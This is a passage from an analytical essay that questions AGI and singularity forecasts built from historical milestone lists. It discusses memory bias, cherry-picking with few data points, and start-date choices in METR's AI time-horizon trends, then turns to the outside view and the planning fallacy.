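He also admits that his wishes may lead him to notice patterns that fit them and ignore those that don't. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the convergence, and should perhaps not expect to live long after 2040. He suspects that Kurzweil made a similar mistake, because the historians whose lists Kurzweil collected are all modern and presumably favour their own time.

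Modis considers the same explanation in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook should be on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was. Fewer events stand out in a society's memory the further back one looks, and Modis, who compiled the list, concedes that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He presents this only as devil's advocacy, and still uses the list for forecasts.

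Neither man measured the effect. Someone could do so by counting how many pages old and new history books give to each century. If memory explains the crowding, lists from 1800, 1900 and 2000 should each converge on a date soon after they were written. If history really is accelerating towards a fixed date, they should all converge on that date. Korotayev mentions an early case from 1909, when the American historian Henry Adams calculated the date of a singularity from human history in two ways and got 1921 from one and 2025 from the other. The first date favours the memory explanation and the second favours a real trend, so his example doesn't settle the question.

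Besides memory, lost evidence could make milestones seem to speed up. Rocks erode and documents rot, so even an unbiased historian would know of fewer events from the distant past. Modis's method may have added to the effect. He looked for clusters of events using periods that lengthened with age, so two events a million years apart would count separately if recent enough but merge if very old. This would tend to spread his milestones evenly over the logarithm of age, even if his 302 events had no natural groups.

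### What happens when the line reaches last month

In 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum made a simple check of Kurzweil's graph in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. Drum mostly agreed with Kurzweil and thought that computers would match human intelligence within decades. But he noticed that the graph's data stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. When he extended the line to the month before he wrote, it implied that inventions on the scale of the telephone and the computer were arriving about a week apart.

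Kurzweil replied by email that extending a graph with two logarithmic axes is not valid. A logarithmic axis that measures time back from the present can't continue into the future, and he said the graph was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. He said forecasts should plot the rate of change on a linear time axis, where he expects an exponential or slightly faster curve. Such a curve reaches enormous values but never becomes infinite.

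Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only through the recent past, which is on the graph. Drum's result also depends on counting age from today. Counted that way, the line always predicts several milestones in the past month, whatever today's date is, so a reader who drew the same line in 1905 or 1525 would have reached the same absurd conclusion. Korotayev avoids this by counting from 2029, although his formula would imply a similar rush of events shortly before that date. Kurzweil's fallback claim is that the graph at least shows past acceleration, but the invented village casts doubt on that too.

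### Whether two independent lists can rule out the artefact

The best reply to these criticisms is that Modis and Panov worked independently and got almost the same curve. Korotayev compared their sources and found no overlap. Modis used only English-language works by Western scientists. Of the thirty works Panov cites, eighteen are by Russian scientists, nine are Russian translations of Western works, and three are Western works in English.

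Even the events on Modis's and Panov's lists are quite different. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven, and few of them match. For instance, Modis includes the first flowering plants, which have no counterpart on Panov's list. Korotayev thinks these differences make the agreement between the curves much more impressive.

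If two lists of largely different events give the same curve, we can rule out copying and the influence of one eccentric source, but not a bias that both compilers share. Suppose two people stand at the ends of two different streets and write down every house they can make out. Both will list many nearby houses and few distant ones, and their lists will thin out in much the same way. The streets have no houses in common, so the likely explanation is eyesight. Similarly, the curve that the two lists of events share probably doesn't depend much on the events. History may be accelerating so uniformly that any sample will show it, or people in different countries may forget the past in similar ways.

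The constant depends mainly on how many events a compiler includes. Modis and Panov both listed between twenty and thirty, which makes it less surprising that both got constants of about two. A compiler who chose about fifty milestones over the same period, instead of 27, would put them closer together. Each would be about 1.4 times as old as the next, and the constant would rise to about 3.4, but the slope would still be −1.

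How closely the dates agree depends on the fitting method. Bellina and colleagues fitted the same two lists differently and got singularity dates of 2058 for Modis's list and 2016 for Panov's, 42 years apart instead of two. Part of the gap arises because Modis counts ages back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues mistakenly count the same ages back from 2020, which puts the joint entry for the Internet and the genome in 2015. Correcting this would move the date for Modis's list to about 2038, still 22 years after the date for Panov's.

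Korotayev also argues from a measurable quantity, human population. He reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next. The waits between the revolutions shrank by about the same factor. This would fit Kremer's account of population and ideas.

But the match follows almost automatically from the two curves. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before 2027, and each event is 2.67 times as far from 2027 as the next, then population must grow 2.67-fold between events. The invented village would show the same match if its population had followed von Foerster's formula. Fomin's result therefore adds little to the two curves, and it applies only to the human part of the list.

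### A theory that predicts the curve

A curve is more believable if there is a mechanism that would produce it. Bellina and colleagues start from the idea that new things are combinations of old ones. Three existing things can be used singly in three ways, in pairs in three ways, and all together in one way. Larger combinations are harder to make work, so Bellina and colleagues give a combination of i things a weight of α^i, where α is a number between zero and one. The total for three things is

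3α + 3α² + α³ = (1 + α)³ − 1

and for M things it is (1 + α)^M − 1. When M is large, subtracting one makes little difference. If new milestones appear in proportion to this total, then

dM/dt = ν × (1 + α)^M

where ν is a constant that sets the time scale. Each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α. A rate that rises by the same factor with every event gives a hyperbola over time:

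rate = 1/(β × (T − t)), with β = ln(1 + α)

where T is the singularity date. This has the same form as Korotayev's formula, and it comes from an assumption about innovation instead of a fit. Bellina and colleagues estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

The derivation correctly shows that a real process could accelerate in this way, but not that one did. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assume that any combination of earlier milestones could matter. Taken literally, this means that the origin of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and the fall of Rome could combine to produce the Internet. The theory makes much more sense for tools and ideas, which people do combine, than for asteroid strikes.

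The model is also flexible. To get von Foerster's population curve, Bellina and colleagues count only pairs, because people reproduce in pairs. For patents, they replace time with the number of technology codes that the US patent office uses to classify inventions. Because they can adjust the model to reproduce each curve once they know its shape, its fit to the milestones is weak evidence that the theory explains them. The model also takes the lists as its data, so if memory shaped them, fitting a theory of innovation to them just attributes the effects of memory to innovation.

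The patents are the most useful part of the paper here, because no historian chose them. The patent office recorded every patent it granted, whether or not anyone remembers it today. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of US patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and has since grown roughly exponentially, with no singularity. We would expect this if the milestone hyperbola came partly from selecting events in hindsight. It doesn't prove that the milestone curve is an artefact, because patents aren't milestones and the rules for granting them have changed.

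### Five milestones that did not arrive

Forecasts from the lists can at least be compared with what happened next. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) looks back at two curves he fitted to his milestones about twenty years earlier, an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which levels off.

Modis's exponential curve is closely related to Korotayev's hyperbola, despite the names. Modis puts the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of the year, so exponential growth means each wait between milestones is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, here about 2.1. The waits add up to a finite time, and the rate of milestones becomes infinite in about 2022. On the logistic curve, the waits begin to lengthen again after the 1990s.

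| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In the update he prepared for a talk in September 2021, Modis counted no new milestones. He says there had been many small advances, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concludes that the exponential forecast failed and that the world is now at or near its maximum rate of change.

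Taken literally, the exponential forecast failed, since milestones do not arrive every few days. But this is weak evidence for the logistic curve, because the memory explanation also predicts this failure. If the crowding comes from looking back, milestones will never arrive at the rate the exponential curve implies, and people in 2100 will still see them crowd together just before their own time. The test therefore can't distinguish a real slowdown from an acceleration that never happened.

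The logistic curve also places the fastest change in the history of the universe in the mid-1990s, only a few years before Modis published his list. He accepts this and uses the curve's symmetry to suggest that the universe has about 15 billion years left. It seems much more likely that the curve peaks in the mid-1990s because the list ends there.

Before the forecasts began, the two curves differed noticeably only at the last point, which depends on the 45-year gap between the milestones of 1950 and 1995. Modis could have listed the microprocessor as a separate milestone in the 1970s. The last three gaps would then have been 50, about 25 and about 20 years, and much of the apparent slowdown would have disappeared.

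The result of the test also depends on who chooses the milestones. For the period before 2000, Modis combined timelines mostly made by other people. He used his own judgement for the years since, having already predicted in 2002 that change would soon slow down. He argues that a real milestone is easy to recognise, because the Internet's importance was obvious as soon as it spread. Schmidhuber (2007) argues the opposite in *2006*, a history of AI, saying that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

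How events are grouped matters just as much. Modis suggests that the milestone of 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars. He would count these as one milestone, just as he had combined radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes. But a compiler who counted them separately could find five milestones, and might conclude that the exponential forecast was only a little early.

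AI shows how easily the count can change. In the 2024 paper, AI is part of a future milestone, but Modis's 2026 list includes it as a past one that ranks with the Internet, which was on the original list. If AI is the 29th milestone and dates from the early 2020s, it arrived about ten years earlier than in the logistic forecast and more than ten years later than in the exponential one. Bellina and colleagues expected the next milestone around 2045, but correcting their starting year moves that to about 2025, and AI would then make their forecast look accurate. Which forecast looks best therefore depends on whether that twenty-year arithmetical error is corrected and on one person's opinion of AI.

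## How cherry-picking arises with few data points

Modis could reasonably have decided not to count AI as a milestone, and every short series depends on decisions like that. Together, these decisions can produce a pattern even if the forecaster is honest and has a good reason for each one.

### A good reason for every choice

Suppose a historian wants to know whether new ways of recording information have arrived faster and faster. She lists writing (about 3300 BCE), paper (about 100 CE), printing (about 1450) and the World Wide Web (about 1990). The gaps are roughly 3,400, 1,350 and 540 years, each about two fifths of the one before. If the pattern continues, the next such invention should arrive around 2206.

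She left out the alphabet, which dates from about 1800 BCE, because she considers it a kind of writing. She dated printing from Gutenberg's press because it made books cheap, although people in China were printing from carved wooden blocks by about 700 CE. Both decisions are sensible, but the pattern depends on them.

| Alphabet | Printing | Gaps (years) | Does every gap shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
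| Left out | Europe, 1450 | 3,400; 1,350; 540 | Yes |
| Left out | China, 700 | 3,400; 600; 1,290 | No |
| Included | Europe, 1450 | 1,500; 1,900; 1,350; 540 | No |
| Included | China, 700 | 1,500; 1,900; 600; 1,290 | No |

The historian is invented, but the statisticians Gelman and Loken found the same thing in published psychology (*The garden of forking paths*, 2013). They think fishing, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports whichever gives the best result, is fairly rare. More often, a researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Each step seems to follow from the theory, so the researcher doesn't notice making a choice.

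Two studies of the menstrual cycle appeared in the same journal in the same year but defined peak fertility differently. The first reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. It counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. The second, about voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Both teams could truthfully say they had followed earlier research. The first team also combined red with pink, but an effect for only red or only pink would have fitted their theory too.

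Gelman and Loken say the evidence for such findings is weaker than it looks, because the usual calculations assume the researcher would have done the same analysis whatever the data showed. They don't claim that the findings must be false.

Someone forecasting AGI from history has at least as much freedom, because they have to decide which events to include, how to date them, which to merge, what to measure, where to start and which curve to fit. For example, they could date the start of industry to the first practical steam engine in 1712 or to the cotton mills of the 1770s. Even with two options for each of these six decisions, there are 64 combinations.

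### How often chance produces an acceleration

Three gaps of different lengths can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and in only one of them is each gap shorter than the last. In general, k gaps can come in k! orders, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If the order is random, the chance that every gap is shorter than the one before is therefore

1/k!

If the gaps between events fell in random order, the chance that each would be shorter than the one before is 1/2 for two gaps, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. Meyer's four dates have three gaps, so they had a one in six chance of showing an acceleration even if nothing was speeding up. Scientists often want a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. To meet that standard, a forecaster would need at least four gaps, and so five events.

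The calculation also assumes that the author chose the events without considering their dates. Suppose instead that there are twenty candidate events, scattered at random through history. The number of ways to choose three of them is

(20 × 19 × 18)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

Each set of three has two gaps, so about 570 of the sets would show an acceleration. Of the 4,845 sets of four, about 800 would. If the set must end with the most recent event, 171 sets of three remain, and about 85 of those show an acceleration. These sets overlap heavily, so they don't amount to hundreds of separate discoveries, but the author needs only one set that shows an acceleration.

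An author can cherry-pick without going through the sets one by one. Someone who knows roughly when things happened and expects an acceleration may find that the events that fit it seem more important than others.

This explanation works much less well for long lists. Ten gaps would shrink in perfect order by chance only once in about 3.6 million tries, so a long list that speeds up consistently needs another explanation, such as the way people remember the past. Hanson's growth modes are different because he counts a new mode only if it is faster than the old one. His doubling times therefore have to shrink, so their order isn't evidence of anything.

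### Choosing cases by their outcome

A forecaster can also go wrong by studying only cases in which the outcome occurred. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five tightly controlled workers and unions while they grew, and several scholars concluded that this control helped.

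Geddes scored the repression of workers in developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or completely controlled by the government). She compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample, it accounted for 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. Many governments had repressed their workers without getting any growth, but earlier studies had left those countries out.

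Scholars who chose the East Asian countries selected them by region, but the region happened to contain many fast growers, so the effect was much the same as if they had selected for fast growth. A forecaster who picks famous events may make this mistake without realising it, because events usually become famous for their large consequences. A list of famous inventions therefore leaves out most of the promising ones that had little effect.

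Geddes also tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats helped to set off the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the kinds of landowners and villages that the theory requires. She found eight serious defeats in war, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any recent defeat. Geddes said this didn't disprove the theory, since she hadn't chosen the countries at random and her measure of threat was crude. But someone who knew only about France, Russia and China would have greatly overestimated how often a threat leads to revolution.

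For forecasts of AGI, the missing cases are large changes that did not speed up growth, such as printing, iron, coins, paper, the compass and gunpowder. These all arrived while Hanson's farming mode continued. Suppose a historian counted twenty innovations of similar importance during the farming era (an invented number, since historians have no agreed list), and one of them led to industry. The success rate would be one in twenty, but in a series that contains only the innovations that started a new mode, it is 100% by construction.

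Technologies that stalled are missing too. Critics of Kurzweil often complain that he chose technologies that had improved exponentially and ignored the others. Aircraft, for example, got faster for decades, but the speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976, and Concorde retired in 2003 without a faster replacement. Processor clock speeds also levelled off, although Kurzweil had expected them to keep rising.

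His defenders can reply that these are the wrong things to measure. Satellites took over much of the work of fast spy planes, and the number of calculations processors do per dollar kept rising after clock speeds stopped. Driving has become much safer even though cars are not much faster. Some of these replies are convincing, but a defender who can switch to a new measure whenever the old one stalls can make almost any technology look as though it kept improving.

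Choosing where a series ends can mislead as much as choosing its events. Geddes describes a study of Chilean inflation by the economist Albert Hirschman, which ended in 1961. Inflation was 33% in both 1958 and 1959, then 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Hirschman thought groups competing for a larger share of the economy would eventually see that higher wages and prices were getting them nowhere. But inflation rose again, and by 1973 Chile had hyperinflation. Geddes thinks the two years of low inflation were probably due to a conservative president who had won with 31% of the vote. Series about AGI usually end at a similar moment, because people tend to compile them just after AI has made impressive progress.

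### The same problem in a well-measured trend

The problem remains even with better measurements. The research organisation METR tests AI systems on software tasks and compares the results with how long the tasks take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's January 2026 update gave three growth rates for the same series of time horizons, depending on where the fit starts (METR, 2026).

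| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The last two columns come from arithmetic on METR's figures. The dates start from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and count a month of full-time work as 167 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon from there takes only five more doublings, but the forecasts are already seventeen months apart.

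METR published all three doubling times, so it didn't hide the choice. But a writer who quotes only the first or only the last could give a very different impression without saying anything false. METR's table includes a margin of error for the fit that starts in 2023, from 107 to 161 days, but none for the fit with the shortest doubling time.

The trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the start date. For this update, METR removed 15 tasks, many of them confusing or easy to cheat on, and added 73 that had passed its quality checks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is a natural result of having no strict rule for choosing them. These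 decisions were sensible, and nobody was trying to make progress look faster, but they still changed the trend.

Later results hardly changed the two slower rates. According to the writer Dror Poleg, METR's fits to data up to April 2026 give 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks its results, has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because METR has too few tasks that the best models can't do.

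METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

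In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the choice of tasks has badly misled forecasters, because tests that a computer can mark favour tidy problems over the messy ones researchers face. He says that, in data from inside OpenAI, horizons on real research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. Five months is a very short period, but his general point is the same one Geddes made about growth, that a requirement can bias a sample even when it seems unrelated to the outcome.

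### When a later start is justified

Starting in 2024 is not necessarily cherry-picking, because if something changed that year, including earlier models could make the forecast worse. Similarly, a doctor measuring how quickly a patient is recovering from an operation would ignore the weeks before it.

Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that reasoning models may have cut the doubling time from about seven months to about three and a half. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's first was o1.

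This is a plausible cause, but it doesn't quite fit the start date. OpenAI released o1 late in 2024, and METR's fastest fit also includes models from earlier that year. One of them, GPT-4o, had a horizon of only five or six minutes. If o1 brought a single large jump, a line that starts just before the jump will be too steep afterwards. Someone who took Fox's explanation seriously would start with o1 itself. It had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes just under a year later. That is three doublings, or one about every 118 days. (This uses only two models, so it is very rough.)

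The unit of measurement may account for some of the jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks which take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of this easier range during 2024, so their horizons could have risen sharply that year without an equally large improvement in ability.

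The best evidence that the break is real would be later models staying on the faster line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months but noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Results from models released after March 2025 can therefore test a hypothesis that METR had published before those results existed.

In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. If horizons doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over three hours. With Fox's doubling time of three and a half months, it would have been nearly eleven hours. METR estimated a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

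Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the margin of error for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, and he thinks the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rate, but even five hours is well above what the slow trend predicts. The slow trend could still hold if METR badly underestimated the earlier model, whose own range went up to 106 minutes. On balance, the result favours faster growth. Fithian's objection does not apply to this result, because it lies above the easy stretch he found.

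Other measures could also help test whether reasoning models caused the break. If they did, similar breaks should appear at about the same time in tests that METR did not design, and models without the new method should have stayed close to the old trend line.

METR's report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raises the same question about a different date. The report, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

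The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Including them seems right, since the question is how fast the company is progressing, but outsiders can't test them.

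### What each check can catch

One remedy is preregistration, which means fixing the selection rule before looking at the data. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a strong link between people's political attitudes and how they judged what they saw. Before publishing, the team repeated the experiment with a large new sample and a plan it could not change. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of confirming the first result if that result was right, but it found no significant effect.

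Nobody can rerun the industrial revolution, and a forecaster who writes down a rule for choosing events today already knows when farming began. Gelman and Loken admit that preregistration would be almost meaningless for data they know well, such as past elections. It is much more useful for future events. For example, a forecaster could announce now that they will count a new growth mode as having begun once world output doubles twice in a row, each time in under five years. A few past events also partly repeated. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, so a forecaster could settle on a rule using Eurasia and then apply it to the Americas.

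A forecaster could also ask other people to choose the events without telling them what the list is for. If most of them included the alphabet in a history of recording information, the invented historian's list would no longer show acceleration. Asking others keeps the forecaster's own hopes from shaping the list, but it doesn't remove biases that everyone shares, such as remembering recent events better.

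Leaving out one event at a time shows how much a forecast depends on each of them. The historian's gaps continue to shrink whichever of her four events she removes, so the acceleration doesn't seem to depend on any one of them. But her forecast changes greatly, with the next invention due in about 2051 without paper and about 3040 without printing. This check would never have revealed the problem with the alphabet, because it only removes events.

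She would have found that problem by reporting every reasonable version. If she also tries ending with the telegraph or the electronic computer instead of the web, she has twelve versions. Each gap is shorter than the one before in only three of them, so the pattern is weak evidence.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) did something similar for METR's results. METR times people on each task and treats their average as exact, which ignores failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The reanalysis handled these times in several other ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring about the human timings, but it doesn't settle which start date to use, and that choice can more than halve the doubling time. Someone also has to decide which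 versions of the analysis are reasonable, and a check like this can't show the effect of a choice that nobody thinks to vary.

Finally, a forecaster can hold back the latest events and try to predict them from the rest. Extrapolating from the historian's first two gaps puts the fourth invention in 1986, close to the web's arrival around 1990, but she already knew about the web when she chose it. If she had chosen the computer instead, the same forecast would have been about 40 years late. Holding back events is a real test only if the author could not have known about them when choosing the data, as with the models that came out after METR's first paper.

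### A systematic search for jumps

None of these checks will turn up cases that nobody thought of, so someone has to look for them. The research group AI Impacts did this for sudden jumps in technology. It gathered historical data on nearly forty trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each new record, it calculated how many years it would have taken to get there at the earlier rate of progress. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858.

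This method is a much better basis for a forecast than a handful of memorable breakthroughs, because it measures every jump in the same unit and keeps the trends that never jumped in the survey.

AI Impacts found ten jumps in about forty trends. Jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general, because AI Impacts investigated many of these trends on somebody's suspicion that they contained a jump. The count also depends on what the researchers measured. A ship can be far ahead of its time in size but ordinary in speed, so a survey that tries more measures will find more jumps.

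A jump also differs from a lasting change in the rate of progress. The *Great Eastern* was so much longer than earlier ships that none exceeded its length for about forty years, and it lost money for its owners. To learn how often an innovation starts a new growth mode, someone would have to do a similar survey of candidates such as iron and the compass, and record what happened to growth after each one.

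## When the outside view works and when it fails

If someone counted what followed iron, printing and the compass, forecasters would have roughly the kind of evidence that psychologists had in mind when they first recommended looking at past cases. Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American military that became a journal article in 1979, starts with a publisher who wants to know how many copies a new novel will sell. The publisher can consider the novel's author, style and plot, which Kahneman and Tversky call singular information, or look up how many copies novels usually sell, which they call distributional information. They argue that people rely mainly on singular information, even when they have very little of it, and that this is perhaps the main error in intuitive prediction.

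Plans tend to run late because many things have to go right. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike, the weather holds and so on. Suppose ten things could each cause a delay, independently, with a probability of 10%. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the building will probably be late even though each delay is unlikely. People who plan step by step tend to miss this, but someone who asks how long such buildings usually take doesn't need to think of the individual delays.

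*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which uses the terms "inside view" and "outside view", describes a forecast that Kahneman's own team got wrong. In 1976 the team was writing a course on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team quietly ignored his answer and finished about eight years later.

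The expert had known about these cases but had not used them until Kahneman asked. In a later account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman admits that the expert's informal survey did not meet scientific standards, but says it was a reasonable basis for a first estimate. This is only one story, and people retell it because the outside view turned out to be right.

### Late theses and expensive railways

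Better evidence comes from studies that would have had a result either way. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, surveyed 37 Canadian students who were finishing an undergraduate thesis. On average, the students expected to submit it in 34 days but took 55. Fewer than a third finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished even within the time they thought they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their guesses were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than others generally did.

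In a later experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish an hour-long computer exercise that was due in one or two weeks. Some got no prompting. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. The rest recalled this and also described how the new exercise might go the same way.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Average error (days) | Finished by predicted time |
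|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past work made hardly any difference to students' predictions by itself. When they also applied it to the new exercise, the optimism disappeared, but the predictions were no more accurate, because they were about as likely to be too late as too early. Even for this small piece of coursework, students who copied their own record would have been too pessimistic. They said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished nearly three days early if they had a week and nearly five days early if they had two.

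Large building projects have a similar record. As Buehler and colleagues mention, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 and cost $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. People remember this project because it went so badly, so it is weak evidence about ordinary projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues therefore compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

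Flyvbjerg turned this into a method called reference class forecasting, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use. The planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each went over budget and raises the new estimate to match. Suppose half of all past railway lines overran by more than 40%. A city that expects a line to cost £200 million should budget £280 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and more for a better chance. *The outside view*, a chapter on the method, notes that planners have used it for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. Both still opened years late and well over budget. The method can't make construction faster, and those in charge can still choose too small a budget.

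The psychologist Philip Tetlock found some support for the outside view in forecasts of world events. He and his colleagues ran tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of things like elections and wars. Tetlock reports that the best forecasters tended to start from how often similar things had happened before and then adjust for the details. His team also tested a training course of less than an hour that included advice to look for comparable past cases. The course improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years. But it taught several techniques, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using base rates.

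### Does this support apply to a handful of unlike events?

Someone predicting the cost of a railway can look up what many similar railways cost in the end, and knows that planners are usually too optimistic. Tetlock's volunteer forecasters had no equally consistent bias to correct, but they could find comparable cases for many of their questions and soon learned whether they had been right.

People judge the uncertainty of their forecasts better when they regularly learn how those forecasts turned out. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some number, such as the population of a country. The number should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature were right about as often as they claimed. They make the same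 sort of forecast every day and find out the next day whether it was right.

Nobody has had that sort of practice with growth modes. It's also unclear which bias needs correcting. Students are too optimistic about when they will finish their own work, but when Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish, they overestimated the time needed. An economist who predicts how AGI will affect growth usually isn't building it. The studies are much more relevant to an AI company's target date for its own system, because plans like that tend to run late.

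A short series can also inspire too much confidence. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict a student's class standing from first-year grades. People made almost the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but they were much more confident when they saw the single B, even though one grade gives less information than two. Three speed-ups may likewise inspire too much confidence because they are similar in size.

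Kahneman and Tversky call some problems "essentially unique", such as predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. These problems have no suitable set of past cases, so an expert has to rely on what is known about the case itself. They also suggest making unlike cases comparable by changing the quantity being predicted. The cost of an opera house is little help in predicting the cost of a tunnel, but the two projects may exceed their budgets by similar percentages, because both overruns depend on how realistic the planners were.

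Hanson similarly compares speed-ups instead of growth rates. A ratio of 250 could in principle apply to foragers, farmers or machines, even though they grow at very different speeds. But cost overruns have a plausible common cause in the way people plan, while it is still disputed whether the speed-ups have one.

Hanson has a good reply to anyone who dismisses his series because AGI is unique: people who know a lot about a project nearly always think it is special. When Buehler's students finished late, they blamed temporary causes specific to that piece of work, so they saw no reason to expect the next one to be late. In a June 2008 blog post, Hanson told readers to expect similar excuses about the next jump in growth, and reminded them that people said the old rules no longer applied during the dot-com boom. A critic therefore has to identify a difference that would change the outcome,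 not just point out that AGI would be new.

### Extending a trend past a change in its causes

Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for ordinary projects. In *Planning Fallacy*, he tells people to ask how long similar projects took, ignore whatever seems special about their own, and accept the answer even if it sounds "hideously long". He objects to using this method for a different sort of problem.

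In *The Weak Inside View*, a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky reserves the outside view for problems that share similar causes with many others and about which people tend to be too optimistic. He would use the strong inside view when every part of a problem behaves predictably, and the weak inside view when the causes have changed, because he expects the outside view to fail there. He admits that he worked out this justification partly after the fact. He was surprised when Hanson suggested checking his theory against past growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers.

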